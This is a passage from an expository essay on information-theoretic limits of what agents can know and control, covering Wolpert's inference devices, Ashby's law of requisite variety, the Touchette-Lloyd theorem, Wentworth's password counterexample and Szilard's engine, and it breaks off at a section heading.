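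Wolpert acknowledges that a device may get credit for reaching a right answer by accident. In his later paper, he proposes a stricter notion called physical knowledge. To know that the sky is blue, a device must be able to answer yes to "Is it blue?", not just no to "Is it green?"

He also wants to avoid concluding that a rock on the Moon knows whether it is in sunlight just because its temperature depends on the light, and he argues that a rock cannot answer questions. But his definitions place no limits on which functions can serve as X and Y. For example, a crystal in the rock might point left or right, whatever the light. We can let left stand for the question "Is the rock in sunlight?" and right for "Is it in shade?", and define the answer as yes if the rock is warm and the crystal points left, or if the rock is cold and the crystal points right. With these choices, the rock counts as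 answering both questions correctly and meets even the stricter definition.

A reader working on agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they reason, made a similar complaint using a video camera. We can treat the brightness of one pixel as a question about how sleepy the camera's owner is, and choose a function Y that estimates sleepiness from the whole picture. The camera then counts as inferring its owner's sleepiness, but all the skill lies in the function that we chose. (Whether information means anything to the system that carries it is the subject of theories of semantic information.)

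This reader liked that the formalism assumes no boundary between agent and world, but judged its condition to be probably necessary for knowledge and not sufficient. This doesn't weaken an impossibility theorem, because a device that fails a loose test also fails every stricter one. But it is a serious weakness for the reader's own purpose of finding out what a machine is modelling and eventually detecting deception, which requires a test that does not pass every system that merely records data.

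### Does the theorem single out agents?

The limit doesn't depend on the predictor being an agent, because an inference device needs neither actions nor goals. Wolpert describes one measuring device that consists only of hardware, with no scientist to read it, and the spins in his grid also count as inference devices. A device's setup and conclusion may depend on the whole universe at all times. The question a device can't answer correctly refers to the device's own answer, but whoever poses the question supplies that reference, so the device needs no concept of itself.

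Wolpert's "self-aware" devices, which keep track of the question they are answering, are closer to agents. He proves that if two such devices have finitely many questions, at most one can ask everything about the other's current question and answer. If the first has ten yes-or-no questions, it has twenty combinations of question and answer, so the second needs at least twenty questions to ask about them all. The second then has at least forty combinations, too many for the first device's ten questions. For the same reason, no such device can ask everything about itself. This proof, too, depends on the number of questions and not on the device's goals or actions.

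Unlike other predictors, agents act on their answers, and those actions can make the answers false even when the question is about an ordinary physical fact. Suppose a garden controller in a rainless climate has to predict each morning whether the lawn will be dry at noon, and turns on the sprinkler only if it answers yes. The lawn will then be wet exactly when the controller predicts that it will be dry, so either answer is wrong. A weather station next door can make the same forecast correctly by watching the controller, because the station's forecast doesn't affect the lawn. If an engineer rewires the sprinkler to run only when the controller answers no, every answer the controller gives will be right, even one it picks at random.

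## How much control can an agent gain from one bit of observation?

How reliably an agent can bring about a particular outcome depends partly on what it observes. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out an early general result on this, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). According to the law, a regulator needs a range of responses large enough to match the range of disturbances it faces.

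### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Suppose a parcel drops at random onto one of nine positions around a circular conveyor, and a robot's goal is for parcels to end up in as few different positions as possible. The robot can leave the conveyor still or turn it by three or six positions. If it sees where the parcel landed, it can always bring the parcel to position 1, 2 or 3.

It cannot do better than that. A given turn always moves parcels from different positions to different positions, so each of the three responses can bring parcels from at most one landing position to any given final position. Parcels from at most three landing positions can therefore end up in the same final position, so nine landing positions need at least three final ones. In general, if there are d disturbances and r responses, and no single response gives two disturbances the same outcome, there must be at least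 d/r outcomes.

Extra responses help only if the robot has the information to choose between them. Suppose it can turn the conveyor by any number of positions, but its sensor shows only whether the parcel landed in positions 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. As before, it can bring every parcel to position 1, 2 or 3, but can do no better. The parcel's landing position has log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of entropy. The sensor provides 1.58 bits about it, and the other 1.58 bits remain as uncertainty about the parcel's final position. Ashby also concluded that a regulator's power to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

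A funnel under the conveyor would bring every parcel to the same place without a sensor. Ashby's simple count excludes funnels because it assumes that no single response gives two different disturbances the same outcome. To include funnels, we need to subtract the control an agent could have achieved without observing anything.

### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

The theorem that does this is named after Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, who proved the inequality given earlier for open-loop and closed-loop control. Let X and Y be the initial and final states of the environment, and let A be the agent's action. The agent's policy reduces the environment's entropy by ΔH = H(X) − H(Y).

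A policy is blind if its action has no mutual information with X, and sighted if its action has some. Earplugs are like a blind policy because they muffle noise without any information about it. Noise-cancelling headphones are like a sighted policy because they pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy, which carries a great deal of information about the noise.

The theorem is

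ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A),

where ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy could achieve from any initial distribution of states. The proof takes three steps:

1. Consider only the occasions on which the policy takes a particular action a. The initial state then has the distribution p(x|a), and the environment changes exactly as it would if a blind policy always took action a from that distribution. So H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ ΔH_blind.
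2. Average over the actions, weighting each by how often the policy takes it. This gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH_blind.
3. By the definition of mutual information, H(X|A) = H(X) − I(X;A), and H(Y|A) is at most H(Y). Hence H(X) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A).

In the important first step, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* treats a controller that observes as a collection of controllers that don't, each acting on its own part of the possible states. Observation only determines which of them acts. Their original proof, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, instead included enough of the surroundings to make a closed system, whose total entropy stays constant. The proof above needs only the rules of probability.

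It also requires nothing specific to agents. The same inequality holds whether X, A and Y are the noise outside a pair of headphones, the sound the headphones play and the sound that reaches the ear, or a city's traffic, a planner's decision and the traffic an hour later.

How much an observation helps an agent control its environment depends on what the available actions do to that environment. Touchette and Lloyd distinguish actions that keep different states different, actions that merge states, and actions with random results. A door that is equally likely to be open or shut can illustrate all three.

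If the only action is to press a button that opens a shut door and shuts an open one, no blind policy can reduce the door's entropy, so ΔH_blind is zero. Suppose the agent has the sensor from the weather example, which is wrong 10% of the time and supplies 0.531 bits of information. The agent presses the button whenever the sensor reports an open door. Afterwards the door is open only if the sensor was wrong, so its entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.469, a reduction equal to the information the sensor supplied.

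A spring that pulls the door shut removes the whole bit without a sensor. It merges the two initial states into one, like the funnel. (Where the lost entropy goes is a question for thermodynamics.)

If the button works only 80% of the time, the door still ends up open one time in ten, even when the agent has a perfect sensor. The agent observes one full bit, but the reduction in entropy is again 0.531 bits.

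### A guessing game with five bits

Actions can be partly merging, as in this game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A player who sees nothing should enter any string except 00000, say 11111. The output is then 00000 if the computer picked 00000 or 11111, which happens with probability 2/32. Each of the other 30 strings has probability 1/32, so the entropy is (2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 = 4.94 bits. A player who can see the first few digits should copy them and fill in the rest with ones, which gives these results:

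| Digits seen | Entropy of the output (bits) | Reduction from 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

The first digit reduces the output's entropy by 0.09 bits, while the fifth reduces it by 2.83. The theorem allows this because it limits the total reduction, not the contribution of each successive bit. The early digits reduce the entropy little on their own because the player still usually guesses wrong.

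To apply the theorem, we need ΔH_blind for this game. If the player always enters 11111, the only two initial strings that lead to the same output are 00000 and 11111. Each output therefore comes from at most two initial strings, so the player can remove at most one bit of entropy. The player removes exactly one bit if the computer picks 00000 or 11111 with probability 1/2 each. Entering strings at random doesn't help, because Touchette and Lloyd show that a randomised blind policy never beats the best single action. So ΔH_blind is 1 bit.

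A player who always reduces the output's entropy to zero has removed five bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the player's entries carry at least four bits of information about the computer's string, and in fact they carry five.

The guarantee is much weaker for the player who sees four digits. The reduction of 2.17 bits implies only 1.17 bits of information, although the entries carry four. We can get a stronger guarantee by testing the same player on different initial strings. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the initial entropy is four bits, and the player's final 1 is always correct. The output entropy falls to zero, which guarantees at least three bits of information.

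Some of the slack comes from the third step of the proof, which replaces H(Y|A) by H(Y). The output is much easier to predict if we know what the player entered. With all 32 strings equally likely, H(Y|A) is 0.94 bits, and using it in place of H(Y) raises the guarantee from 1.17 bits to 3.06. But to calculate H(Y|A) we have to record the player's entries, and with those we could usually calculate the mutual information directly. The original inequality is more useful when we can observe only what happens to the environment.

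The theorem does not work in reverse, since information need not lead to control. A player who sees all five digits and always enters the opposite of each has five bits of information but never matches the computer's string. This player does slightly worse than one who sees nothing.

### Why one bit can be worth more than one bit

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* describes feedback as essentially a zero-sum game, in which each bit of information lets an agent remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what blind control could remove. But the blind control in this comparison may start from any initial distribution, including one much easier than the distribution the agent faces.

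A harsher version of the game makes the difference clear. Suppose a wrong guess now makes the computer output one of the 31 non-zero strings at random. No blind policy can reduce entropy in this game from any initial distribution, so ΔH_blind is zero. (Entropy stays the same if, for example, the computer always picks the string that the player always enters.)

Now suppose the computer picks between two strings with equal probability. A player who sees one distinguishing digit always guesses correctly and reduces the entropy from one bit to zero. A blind player can guess correctly at most half the time. The output is then 00000 half the time and otherwise one of 31 equally likely strings, so its entropy is 1 + ½ log₂ 31 = 3.48 bits. On this distribution, one bit of observation makes the output's entropy 3.48 bits lower than it is with blind play.

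The theorem still holds, because the sighted player removed one bit and had one bit of information. But it would be false if we defined ΔH_blind using the same initial distribution for both players. The blind player adds 2.48 bits here, so the inequality would become 1 ≤ −2.48 + 1.

So an agent can gain far more than one bit of control from one bit of observation if we compare it with a blind agent in the same situation. It can't gain more than one bit over the best result of blind control in any situation. (A short password that triggers a large effect raises the same issue on a larger scale.)

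In return, the harsher game gives better evidence of what a player has observed. The player who sees four digits still reduces the entropy from four bits to zero when every string ends in 1. Because ΔH_blind is zero, this reduction guarantees that the player observed all four bits.

### Goals other than low entropy

The generous baseline can also make the theorem uninformative. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent has an errand to run. It can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. The outcome is a success if the agent goes out with an umbrella on a rainy day or without one on a dry day, and a failure otherwise.

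An agent that succeeds 99% of the time must have some information about the weather, but the theorem doesn't show this. The weather has one bit of entropy and the outcome has 0.08 bits, so the agent removes 0.92 bits. A blind agent that always stays at home always fails, so its outcome has no entropy and it removes the full bit. Because the first agent removes less than the blind one, the theorem gives no lower bound above zero on its information.

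A generalisation of the theorem from August 2026 avoids this by measuring how far the outcomes are from a goal. The goal is a probability distribution g over outcomes, which here gives success a probability of 1. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(g‖p) = Σ g(y) log₂ (g(y)/p(y)),

which is the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who expects outcomes to follow p when they really follow g. A policy's loss is the divergence between the goal and the outcomes the policy produces in each kind of weather, averaged over the weather.

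The best blind policy in this example is to go out every day and toss a coin to decide whether to take an umbrella. It succeeds half the time in both kinds of weather, so its loss is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Staying at home has infinite loss because it never succeeds. A policy that always succeeds has zero loss, so by the generalised theorem its action must carry at least one bit about the weather, and it carries exactly one.

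For a policy that always meets its goal, this guarantee follows from the data-processing inequality. We can construct a blind policy that chooses actions at random, with the same overall frequencies as the original policy. The average divergence between the original policy's choice of action and the blind policy's is I(X;A). The environment then turns actions into outcomes, which can't increase the divergence. Since the original policy's outcomes match the goal, the blind policy's loss is at most I(X;A). The best blind policy does at least as well, so its loss is also at most I(X;A).

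For imperfect policies, the theorem has a correction term that shrinks to zero as the policy's loss does. Even with this term, the theorem shows that the agent with the 99% success rate has information about the weather.

Unlike ΔH_blind, the new baseline keeps the initial distribution fixed, which also makes it possible to extend the idea to goals. Suppose we measured success by expected utility and let the baseline be the best result a blind agent could get in any weather. That would be the result of an agent that leaves its umbrella at home in a world where it never rains. This agent would always succeed, so no sighted policy could do better. In general, expected utility is an average over situations, so the best single combination of situation and action always does at least as well as any policy.

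The new version can also handle goals with high entropy. A good poker player sometimes has to choose at random between raising, calling and folding, because opponents would exploit anything predictable. Reducing the entropy of the player's moves would make them play worse.

However, the divergence severely penalizes a policy that always fails in one kind of situation. Always taking an umbrella succeeds on half of all days, just as tossing a coin does, but its loss is infinite because it never succeeds on dry days. The two policies are equally good if only the number of successful errands matters. The guarantee therefore concerns agents that succeed in every kind of situation, and an agent with a good average may need less information.

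### What the best policy reveals about its world

The theorems so far concern information about the environment's present state. A policy can also carry information about how the environment works. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) derives the exact amount for an environment with n states and m possible actions.

In a simple example, an agent is in a building with three rooms, each with a red and a blue button. Pressing a button moves the agent to one of the rooms (possibly the same one) with probabilities that depend on the button and the current room. One room contains a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A policy specifies which button to press in each room, so there are 2³ = 8 policies.

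Suppose an onlooker knows where the reward is but knows nothing about the buttons, and so treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Swapping the two buttons in a room turns any building where red is the right choice there into one where blue is, and vice versa, so each of the eight policies is best in the same share of possible buildings. Exact ties have probability zero, so that share is one-eighth, and an onlooker who is told which policy is best gains three bits of information.

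In general there are mⁿ policies, and the best one carries n log₂ m bits about the environment. Harwood and colleagues prove this for every reward function that does not give all states the same reward. The result holds whether the agent maximises total reward over a fixed period, discounted reward or long-run average reward. The reward must depend only on the states, because if pressing red carried a reward of its own, swapping the buttons would change the problem.

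No deterministic policy of this kind could carry more than n log₂ m bits, because there are only mⁿ such policies. The best policy therefore carries the maximum possible amount, but this is still much less than a full description of the environment. In the building with three rooms, specifying the transition probabilities takes twelve real numbers, and three bits determine none of them exactly.

An agent that can pursue many goals reveals more about its environment. Harwood and colleagues build on work by the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal models to study agents. The group proved that we can extract an approximate model of the whole environment from any policy that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. The method is like offering the agent a series of bets, in which it chooses between making a certain transition happen at least k times in a hundred attempts and making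 it happen fewer than k times. The value of k at which a competent agent switches its choice reveals the transition's probability.

The result for a single reward depends on the strong assumptions that the agent always sees which state it is in and that the onlooker's initial beliefs treat the actions alike. An onlooker who already expected red to be the better button would learn less from finding out that it is.

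The result also doesn't show where the information came from. An engineer who knew the building could write the best policy into a table with three entries, and a simple machine could follow the table without observing how the buttons work. The table would carry the same three bits as the policy of an agent that had explored the building and planned its route. The result therefore doesn't show that a successful agent contains anything like a map, although the bits that determine its actions must come from somewhere.

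### How much information does continuous control need?

Most agents have to keep acting. A thermostat, for example, has to keep correcting the temperature because heat keeps leaking out. For such tasks, the relevant limit is on the rate at which an agent takes in information.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* examines chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. If each time step doubles the range of positions a system might be in, a controller needs at least one bit per step to keep that range from growing. To hold the system within one millimetre, for example, the controller must locate it to within half a millimetre before each step, because the step will double the remaining uncertainty.

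The data rate theorem, which control engineers developed in the early 2000s, gives the general rule for linear deterministic systems. To stabilise one, a controller must receive information faster than the sum of the rates at which deviations grow in the system's unstable directions. Directions in which deviations shrink by themselves don't add to this requirement. For example, if a pole balanced on a cart tips so that its deviation from upright doubles every half second, the controller needs more than two bits per second. With two such poles that move independently, it needs more than four.

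This gives a threshold for keeping the pole up at all, but not the information needed to hold it within one degree instead of five. It also doesn't account for random disturbances. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that covers both precision and disturbances.

They consider a system that a controller keeps in a steady state, meaning that the probabilities of its possible states stay constant. If the controller suddenly stopped, the system's entropy would start to rise at some rate. Leighton and colleagues show that the controller needs information at least at that rate:

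information rate ≥ rate at which the uncontrolled system gains entropy.

In one short interval, the controller first shifts the system, and then the uncontrolled dynamics act on it. In a steady state, the shift has to remove as much entropy as the dynamics add. A shift of a fixed size moves different states to different states, so it removes no entropy by itself. As in the Touchette-Lloyd theorem with a baseline of zero, the entropy removed can't exceed the information the controller used to choose the shift.

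A controller cannot use memory to get around this limit. It may remember everything it has observed and done, so Leighton and colleagues count only the information about the system's state that its latest action adds to its earlier ones. The data-processing inequality implies that the information past actions carry about the state decays under the uncontrolled dynamics. In a steady state, new information has to make up for that loss.

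### Keeping a noisy bit correct

The simplest example is a single bit that flips at random, on average γ times per unit of time. The controller wants it to be 0 and keeps it there for a fraction ρ of the time. If the controller stopped, flips would take the bit out of the correct state at the rate γρ and bring it back at the rate γ(1 − ρ). The probability of the correct state would therefore fall at the rate γ(2ρ − 1). Each small loss of probability raises the entropy by ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) times that loss, so

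information rate ≥ γ(2ρ − 1) ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

This formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With one flip per unit of time, keeping the bit correct 70% of the time takes at least 0.4 × 0.847 = 0.34 nats per unit of time. The minimum rises to 1.76 nats for 90% and 4.5 nats for 99%. It is zero for 50%, because the flips alone leave the bit correct half the time.

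Keeping the bit correct 99% of the time takes this much information, even with only one flip per unit of time, because the controller has to notice each flip within about a hundredth of a unit. Locating a flip that precisely takes roughly ln 100 = 4.6 nats, which is close to the exact figure. The required information grows without limit as the target approaches 100%.

Leighton and colleagues find that the most efficient controller sometimes flips the bit when it is already correct. To keep the bit correct 70% of the time, this controller flips it once per unit of time on average, and three in ten of those flips create an error instead of correcting one. A controller that never made mistakes would need fewer flips, but it would have to be certain before each one that the bit was wrong, and that certainty takes more information than the saved flips justify.

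The best controller applies the noise in reverse. Of the random flips, seven in ten turn a correct bit into a wrong one, and three in ten do the opposite. Of the controller's flips, seven in ten turn a wrong bit into a correct one, and three in ten do the opposite. Leighton and colleagues prove that such a reversal reaches the bound whenever the random changes don't depend on the system's state. When they do, it is often close to the best, but there is no general proof.

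The same bound shows what the data rate theorem leaves out. Suppose deviations in some direction grow at the rate λ, random disturbances spread the system with diffusion coefficient D, and the controller holds it to a bell curve with variance σ². Without control, the entropy would grow at the rate

λ + D/σ².

The term λ is the data rate theorem's threshold, and D/σ² is the additional information rate needed for precision. Halving the typical error quadruples D/σ². If the system is stable, λ is negative, and the two terms sum to zero when σ² equals the variance the system would have without control. Keeping the variance below that level requires information, even though the data rate theorem would require none.

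The bound becomes negative if the aim is to spread the system more widely than it would spread by itself. The controller may then need no information, since it can spread the system by adding noise. The proof assumes that the uncontrolled system's next change depends only on its present state, and it does not cover moving a system from one state to another by a deadline.

### Bacteria and the price of a heading

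Leighton and colleagues apply their bound to bacteria that swim towards food. In their model, a swimmer moves at constant speed in two dimensions while random turning keeps changing its heading. They measure its performance by its average speed towards higher food concentrations. Random turning would soon make every heading equally likely, so the swimmer needs a steady supply of information to keep making progress.

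When information is scarce, the bound implies that speed towards food grows with the square root of the information rate, so doubling the speed takes four times as much information. The best possible swimmer would continuously steer back towards the food, left or right as needed. Bacteria usually can't do this, because they typically measure whether the concentration is rising or falling as they swim, which indicates whether they are getting closer to the food but not which way to turn.

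*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims straight, then tumbles to face a random new direction. It tumbles less often when conditions are improving. In the model, even the best version of this strategy falls well short of the bound. Other species, including *Vibrio cholerae*, reverse direction instead. Leighton and colleagues prove that reversing at a rate that depends on the current heading can get arbitrarily close to the bound when the information rate is low enough. This strategy requires neither memory nor the ability to tell left from right.

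Swimming bacteria have a measured information rate of around a hundredth of a bit per second, which is low enough to make the comparison of strategies relevant. Leighton and colleagues therefore consider it plausible that the reversing species evolved the best strategy available to them. The evidence is indirect, because the rate was measured in *E. coli*, which tumbles, and the strategies were compared in a simplified model. The bound depends only on the random turning and on how well the swimmer keeps its heading, so a navigator who planned every turn would need at least as much information to make the same progress.

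## If a short password can trigger a large effect, does the limit on control fail?

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, gave an example in which 50 bits of observation yield a million bits of control. The example refuted his earlier conjecture, a precise version of the guess that an agent gains at most n bits of control by observing n more bits about its situation.

### Control as a message

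Wentworth measures control, which he calls optimization, by how much the outcome reveals about the agent's goal. The agent receives a random goal G, makes an observation O, and chooses an action A that may depend on both. The outcome Y depends on A and O. The agent's control is the mutual information I(G;Y) when it chooses its actions in the best possible way. An agent that can bring about any of eight outcomes on request has three bits of control, and one whose actions don't affect the outcome has none.

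This treats the agent as the sender of a message, the onlooker as the receiver and O as noise on the line. A blind agent's control is then the capacity of the line, the largest number of bits per use that a sender can get through it. Wentworth's conjecture was that telling the sender about the noise raises the capacity by at most the amount of information it receives:

C_sighted − C_blind ≤ H(O).

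The conjecture holds for the door from the earlier example, which is equally likely to be open or shut and has a button that reverses its position. Suppose a coin toss decides which way the agent should leave it. If the agent can't see the door, its final position is random whatever the agent does, so the onlooker learns nothing about the goal. If the agent looks first, it can always leave the door as required, and the onlooker learns one bit. (In logic, this is the exclusive-or, or XOR, of the door's position and the agent's action.)

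### Fifty bits for a million

Suppose a random 50-bit password guards a line that can carry a million bits. The agent enters a guess at the password, followed by a million-bit message. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message. Otherwise, the outcome is all zeros.

An agent that has seen the password can get any message through, so it has a million bits of control. A blind agent guesses correctly with probability 2^−50, so its control is only

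2^−50 × 1,000,000 ≈ 9 × 10^−10 bits,

or about a billionth of a bit. If it made one attempt a second and the password changed each time, it would get a message through about once in 36 million years. Seeing the 50 bits therefore adds almost exactly a million bits of control, and the conjecture is false.

The million bits come from the goal, which determines the message. The password only lets the message through.

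Jafar had shown in *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information*, work he presented in 2005, that the conjecture can fail with even one bit of observation. In his channel, the sender transmits a whole number, and a hidden coin toss decides whether even or odd numbers get through. The receiver sees a blank in place of any other number. With 2N numbers to choose from, a sender who knows the result of the toss can convey log₂(N + 1) bits, while one who doesn't can convey only ½ log₂ N + ½. If N is 2^20, about a million, the first sender can convey 20 bits and the second 10.5. The difference grows without limit as N increases.

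The bit helps only if it arrives before the sender acts. A sender who learns after each transmission which numbers were getting through knows every past toss but nothing about the next one. Jafar notes that this kind of feedback does not raise the capacity.

He also proves that the one-for-one limit holds for the receiver: if the receiver gets n extra bits, the capacity rises by at most n. This is because the extra bits can't add more than their own entropy to the information the outcome already provides. Extra bits given to the sender can each raise the capacity by more than one bit because the sender can use them to change what it transmits.

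The receiver's limit also gives a ceiling on what the agent can gain. Wentworth suspected that each observed bit could roughly double an agent's control, and a short argument supports something close to this. Suppose O consists of n bits and all its values are equally likely. A blind agent can pick one value and act as a sighted agent would if it saw that value. It will be right with probability 2^−n. If the onlooker knew O, the blind agent would therefore have at least 2^−n times the control that the sighted agent has when O takes that value. Taking O away from the onlooker costs at most n bits. This is true for every value of O, so

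C_sighted ≤ 2^n (C_blind + n).

An agent with one bit of observation can have at most twice the control it would have blind, plus two bits. The two extra bits are needed for cases like the door, where a blind agent has no control, so doubling it still gives zero.

A bit can also be worth more than a bit in ordinary feedback control, without any lock. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, study a controller whose commands have an unpredictable effect. They define control capacity as the average number of times per step that the controller can halve the system's distance from its target. If a command of strength 1 moves the system by a random amount B, the capacity is the largest value of

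E[log₂(1/|1 + Bd|)]

for any number d, where E stands for the average over B and d sets how strongly the controller responds to a deviation.

For example, suppose B is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, like a thruster that often pushes the wrong way. The formula gives a capacity of 0.59 bits per step. If the controller learns the direction of each push in advance, which is one bit of information, the capacity rises by 1.25 bits to 1.84. That gain can decide whether the system can be stabilised at all. If its deviation doubles at every step, the controller needs a capacity of at least one bit, even for the weakest kind of stability that Ranade and Sahai consider. They find that later bits of information tend to raise the capacity by about one bit each, and that for some actuators the first bit raises it by less than one.

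### Why the Touchette-Lloyd theorem still holds

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem limits the advantage of sighted control over the best blind control to at most the information the agent uses. The password does not contradict this, partly because the theorem concerns how far a policy lowers the environment's entropy, whereas Wentworth's measure concerns how freely the agent can choose the outcome. A blind agent facing the lock almost always produces the same row of zeros, so its outcome has almost no entropy even though it has almost no control in Wentworth's sense. An agent that knows the password produces whatever message its goal requires, so over many random goals its outcomes have a million bits of entropy.

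But a small change to the lock produces the same gap in entropy. Suppose the lock guards a register of a million random digits, each 0 or 1. The right password lets the agent set them all to zero, while a wrong one leaves them as they are. An agent that has seen the password removes a million bits of entropy using 50 bits of information. A blind agent removes 2^−50 × 1,000,000 bits, again about a billionth of a bit.

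The theorem still holds here because its baseline, ΔH_blind, allows any initial distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. A policy that always enters that password clears the register every time without observing anything. ΔH_blind is therefore a million bits, and the theorem requires only that

1,000,000 ≤ 1,000,000 + 50.

The baseline has absorbed the whole effect of the lock, so the theorem can't even show that the agent saw the password.

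Wentworth's conjecture becomes true but trivial with the same kind of baseline. Suppose C_blind is the control a blind agent would have under whichever distribution of O suits it best. A sighted agent's control is at most an average, over the values of O, of what an agent could achieve if it knew that O always took that value. As with expected utility, the best single case is at least as good as the average, so no sighted agent can have more control than C_blind. In the door example, the baseline becomes a door that is always shut, where looking adds nothing.

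### Who built the lock?

Some readers felt Wentworth's counterexample was a cheat, since a password works because someone has built a lock that responds to it, and most of the world does not respond to secret formulas. One of them argued that a switch that sends the world down one of two paths gives its user only one bit of control, and that most of the optimization went into narrowing the possible futures to those two paths.

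A switch, such as a button that opens a thousand doors when pressed and closes them when released, can have a large effect. But it allows only two outcomes, so its user has one bit of control by Wentworth's measure. A skier who can choose whether to set off an avalanche also has one bit of control, even though nobody designed the slope as a switch. The password is different because it lets its user choose among 2^1,000,000 outcomes.

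The history of the lock also doesn't support the original conjecture, because the conjecture compares two agents facing the same lock. That history could matter in a broader measure that counts the lock as well as the observation, but it is unclear how much the lock should add.

Another reader modelled the world as a string of bits whose laws are a list of simple operations on them. Suppose each operation compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. In a world of about a billion bits, specifying one position takes 30 bits. A lock with a one-bit password that swaps a million pairs of bits needs a million operations with four positions each, or 120 million bits, which is far more than the control the lock provides. But the operations follow such a regular pattern that a loop can replace them. The loop needs only four starting positions and a count, so the description shrinks to about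 140 bits, far fewer than the lock's control.

Real laws of nature are regular too, so a little knowledge of them can apply in many situations. Someone who knows which catalyst helps turn nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia can use that fact in every fertiliser plant. The reader who built the model concluded that, because knowledge can be compressed in this way, bits of knowledge probably do not have to outnumber bits of control.

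The model also supports the reply that a lock may have a large effect on one part of the world without having one on the whole. The model's laws are reversible, so two different states of the world never become the same state. The lock therefore can't overwrite the million random digits in the register. It has to swap them with a million bits that the agent has prepared in its own store. The swap lowers the register's entropy by a million bits and raises the store's by the same amount, so the entropy of the whole is unchanged. The password therefore only lets the agent move order it already has into the register.

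### What a conservation law for control would have to count

Wentworth suggested looking for such a law with an argument modeled on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. The argument would bound the mutual information between the agent's policy and the whole world, including the agent. A lock could then greatly increase the agent's control over one part of the world without increasing its control over the whole.

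He also saw that this might be trivial, because the world includes the memory that stores the policy. The world's state therefore carries all the information in the policy whatever the agent does, and the mutual information between the two equals the policy's entropy. By this measure, an agent that writes its goal in a notebook and does nothing else has as much control as one that achieves the goal.

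We get a more useful limit by counting the bits an agent puts out instead of the bits it takes in. Suppose an online game accepts 10,000 yes-or-no choices a second. A player makes 36 million choices in an hour, and random choices would match all of them with probability 2^−36,000,000. So if a player can reliably make something happen, random choices must have at least about that probability of making it happen too. This holds even if the player watches the screen, because random choices are just as likely to match ones that depend on what the player sees. The same limit applies to the lock, since the agent has to enter all million bits of its message as well as the password. But we can't use this limit to work out how much control an agent gains from each bit it observes.

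Bode's integral describes a trade-off in control theory. In its simplest form, it applies to a linear feedback loop around a system that is stable by itself. The logarithm of the factor by which feedback amplifies disturbances must average zero over all frequencies. If a controller halves disturbances across half the range of frequencies, it must on average double them across the other half. According to *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), information-theoretic versions of such limits hold for any controller that keeps the system stable without seeing the future, including one that learns. Some versions also cover controllers with side information. These results limit how well a controller can suppress disturbances, but not how many outcomes an agent can choose between.

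A conservation law that covered the password would have to measure control over something other than the agent's own records, or writing in a notebook would count as control. It would have to compare blind and sighted agents in the same situation, because the more generous baseline hides what the observation contributed. It would also have to count the prepared bits the agent uses up, its knowledge of the rules, and the construction of any lock, as well as its observations. Nobody appears to have proved such a law. The lock is probably the hardest part to count, since the same lock could be 120 million bits or 140 bits depending on how we describe it, and there is no agreed measure of how likely locks are to arise in a world with simple laws.

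## Can an agent escape the second law of thermodynamics by measuring?

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total thermodynamic entropy of an isolated system does not fall on average. So no machine can run in a cycle by taking heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turning all of it into work. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a creature, now called Maxwell's demon, that seems able to break this law just by observing. The demon watches the molecules in two chambers of gas at the same temperature and opens a tiny door between them so that fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones on the other. One chamber becomes hot and the other cold, and an engine can run on the difference.

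A simple mechanism can't replace the demon. In 1912 Marian Smoluchowski considered a door with a weak spring, which molecules can push open from one side only. A door light enough for a molecule to open is also light enough for heat to shake, so it soon flaps at random and lets molecules through in both directions. Smoluchowski left open whether an intelligent being could succeed where the spring fails. If it could, agents would be exempt from a law that binds every other subsystem.

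### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box whose walls stay at temperature T. His engine works in five steps:

1. Slide a thin partition into the middle of the box. The molecule is now in the left or the right half, with equal probability.
2. Measure which half it is in, and record the result in a one-bit memory.
3. Attach a weight so that it rises as the partition moves towards the empty half. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and slowly pushes it to the end of the box.
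4. Remove the partition. The molecule again has the whole box to itself.
5. Reset the memory to 0 for the next cycle.

A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. As the volume grows from V/2 to V, the molecule does work equal to the integral of that pressure over the change in volume, which is kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The molecule doesn't cool down, because the walls replace the energy it loses.

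The agent needs the measurement because otherwise it would attach the weight on the wrong side half the time and gain nothing on average. After step 4, heat from the walls has lifted the weight, the box is back in its original state, and the only other change is in the memory.

### The cost of resetting the memory

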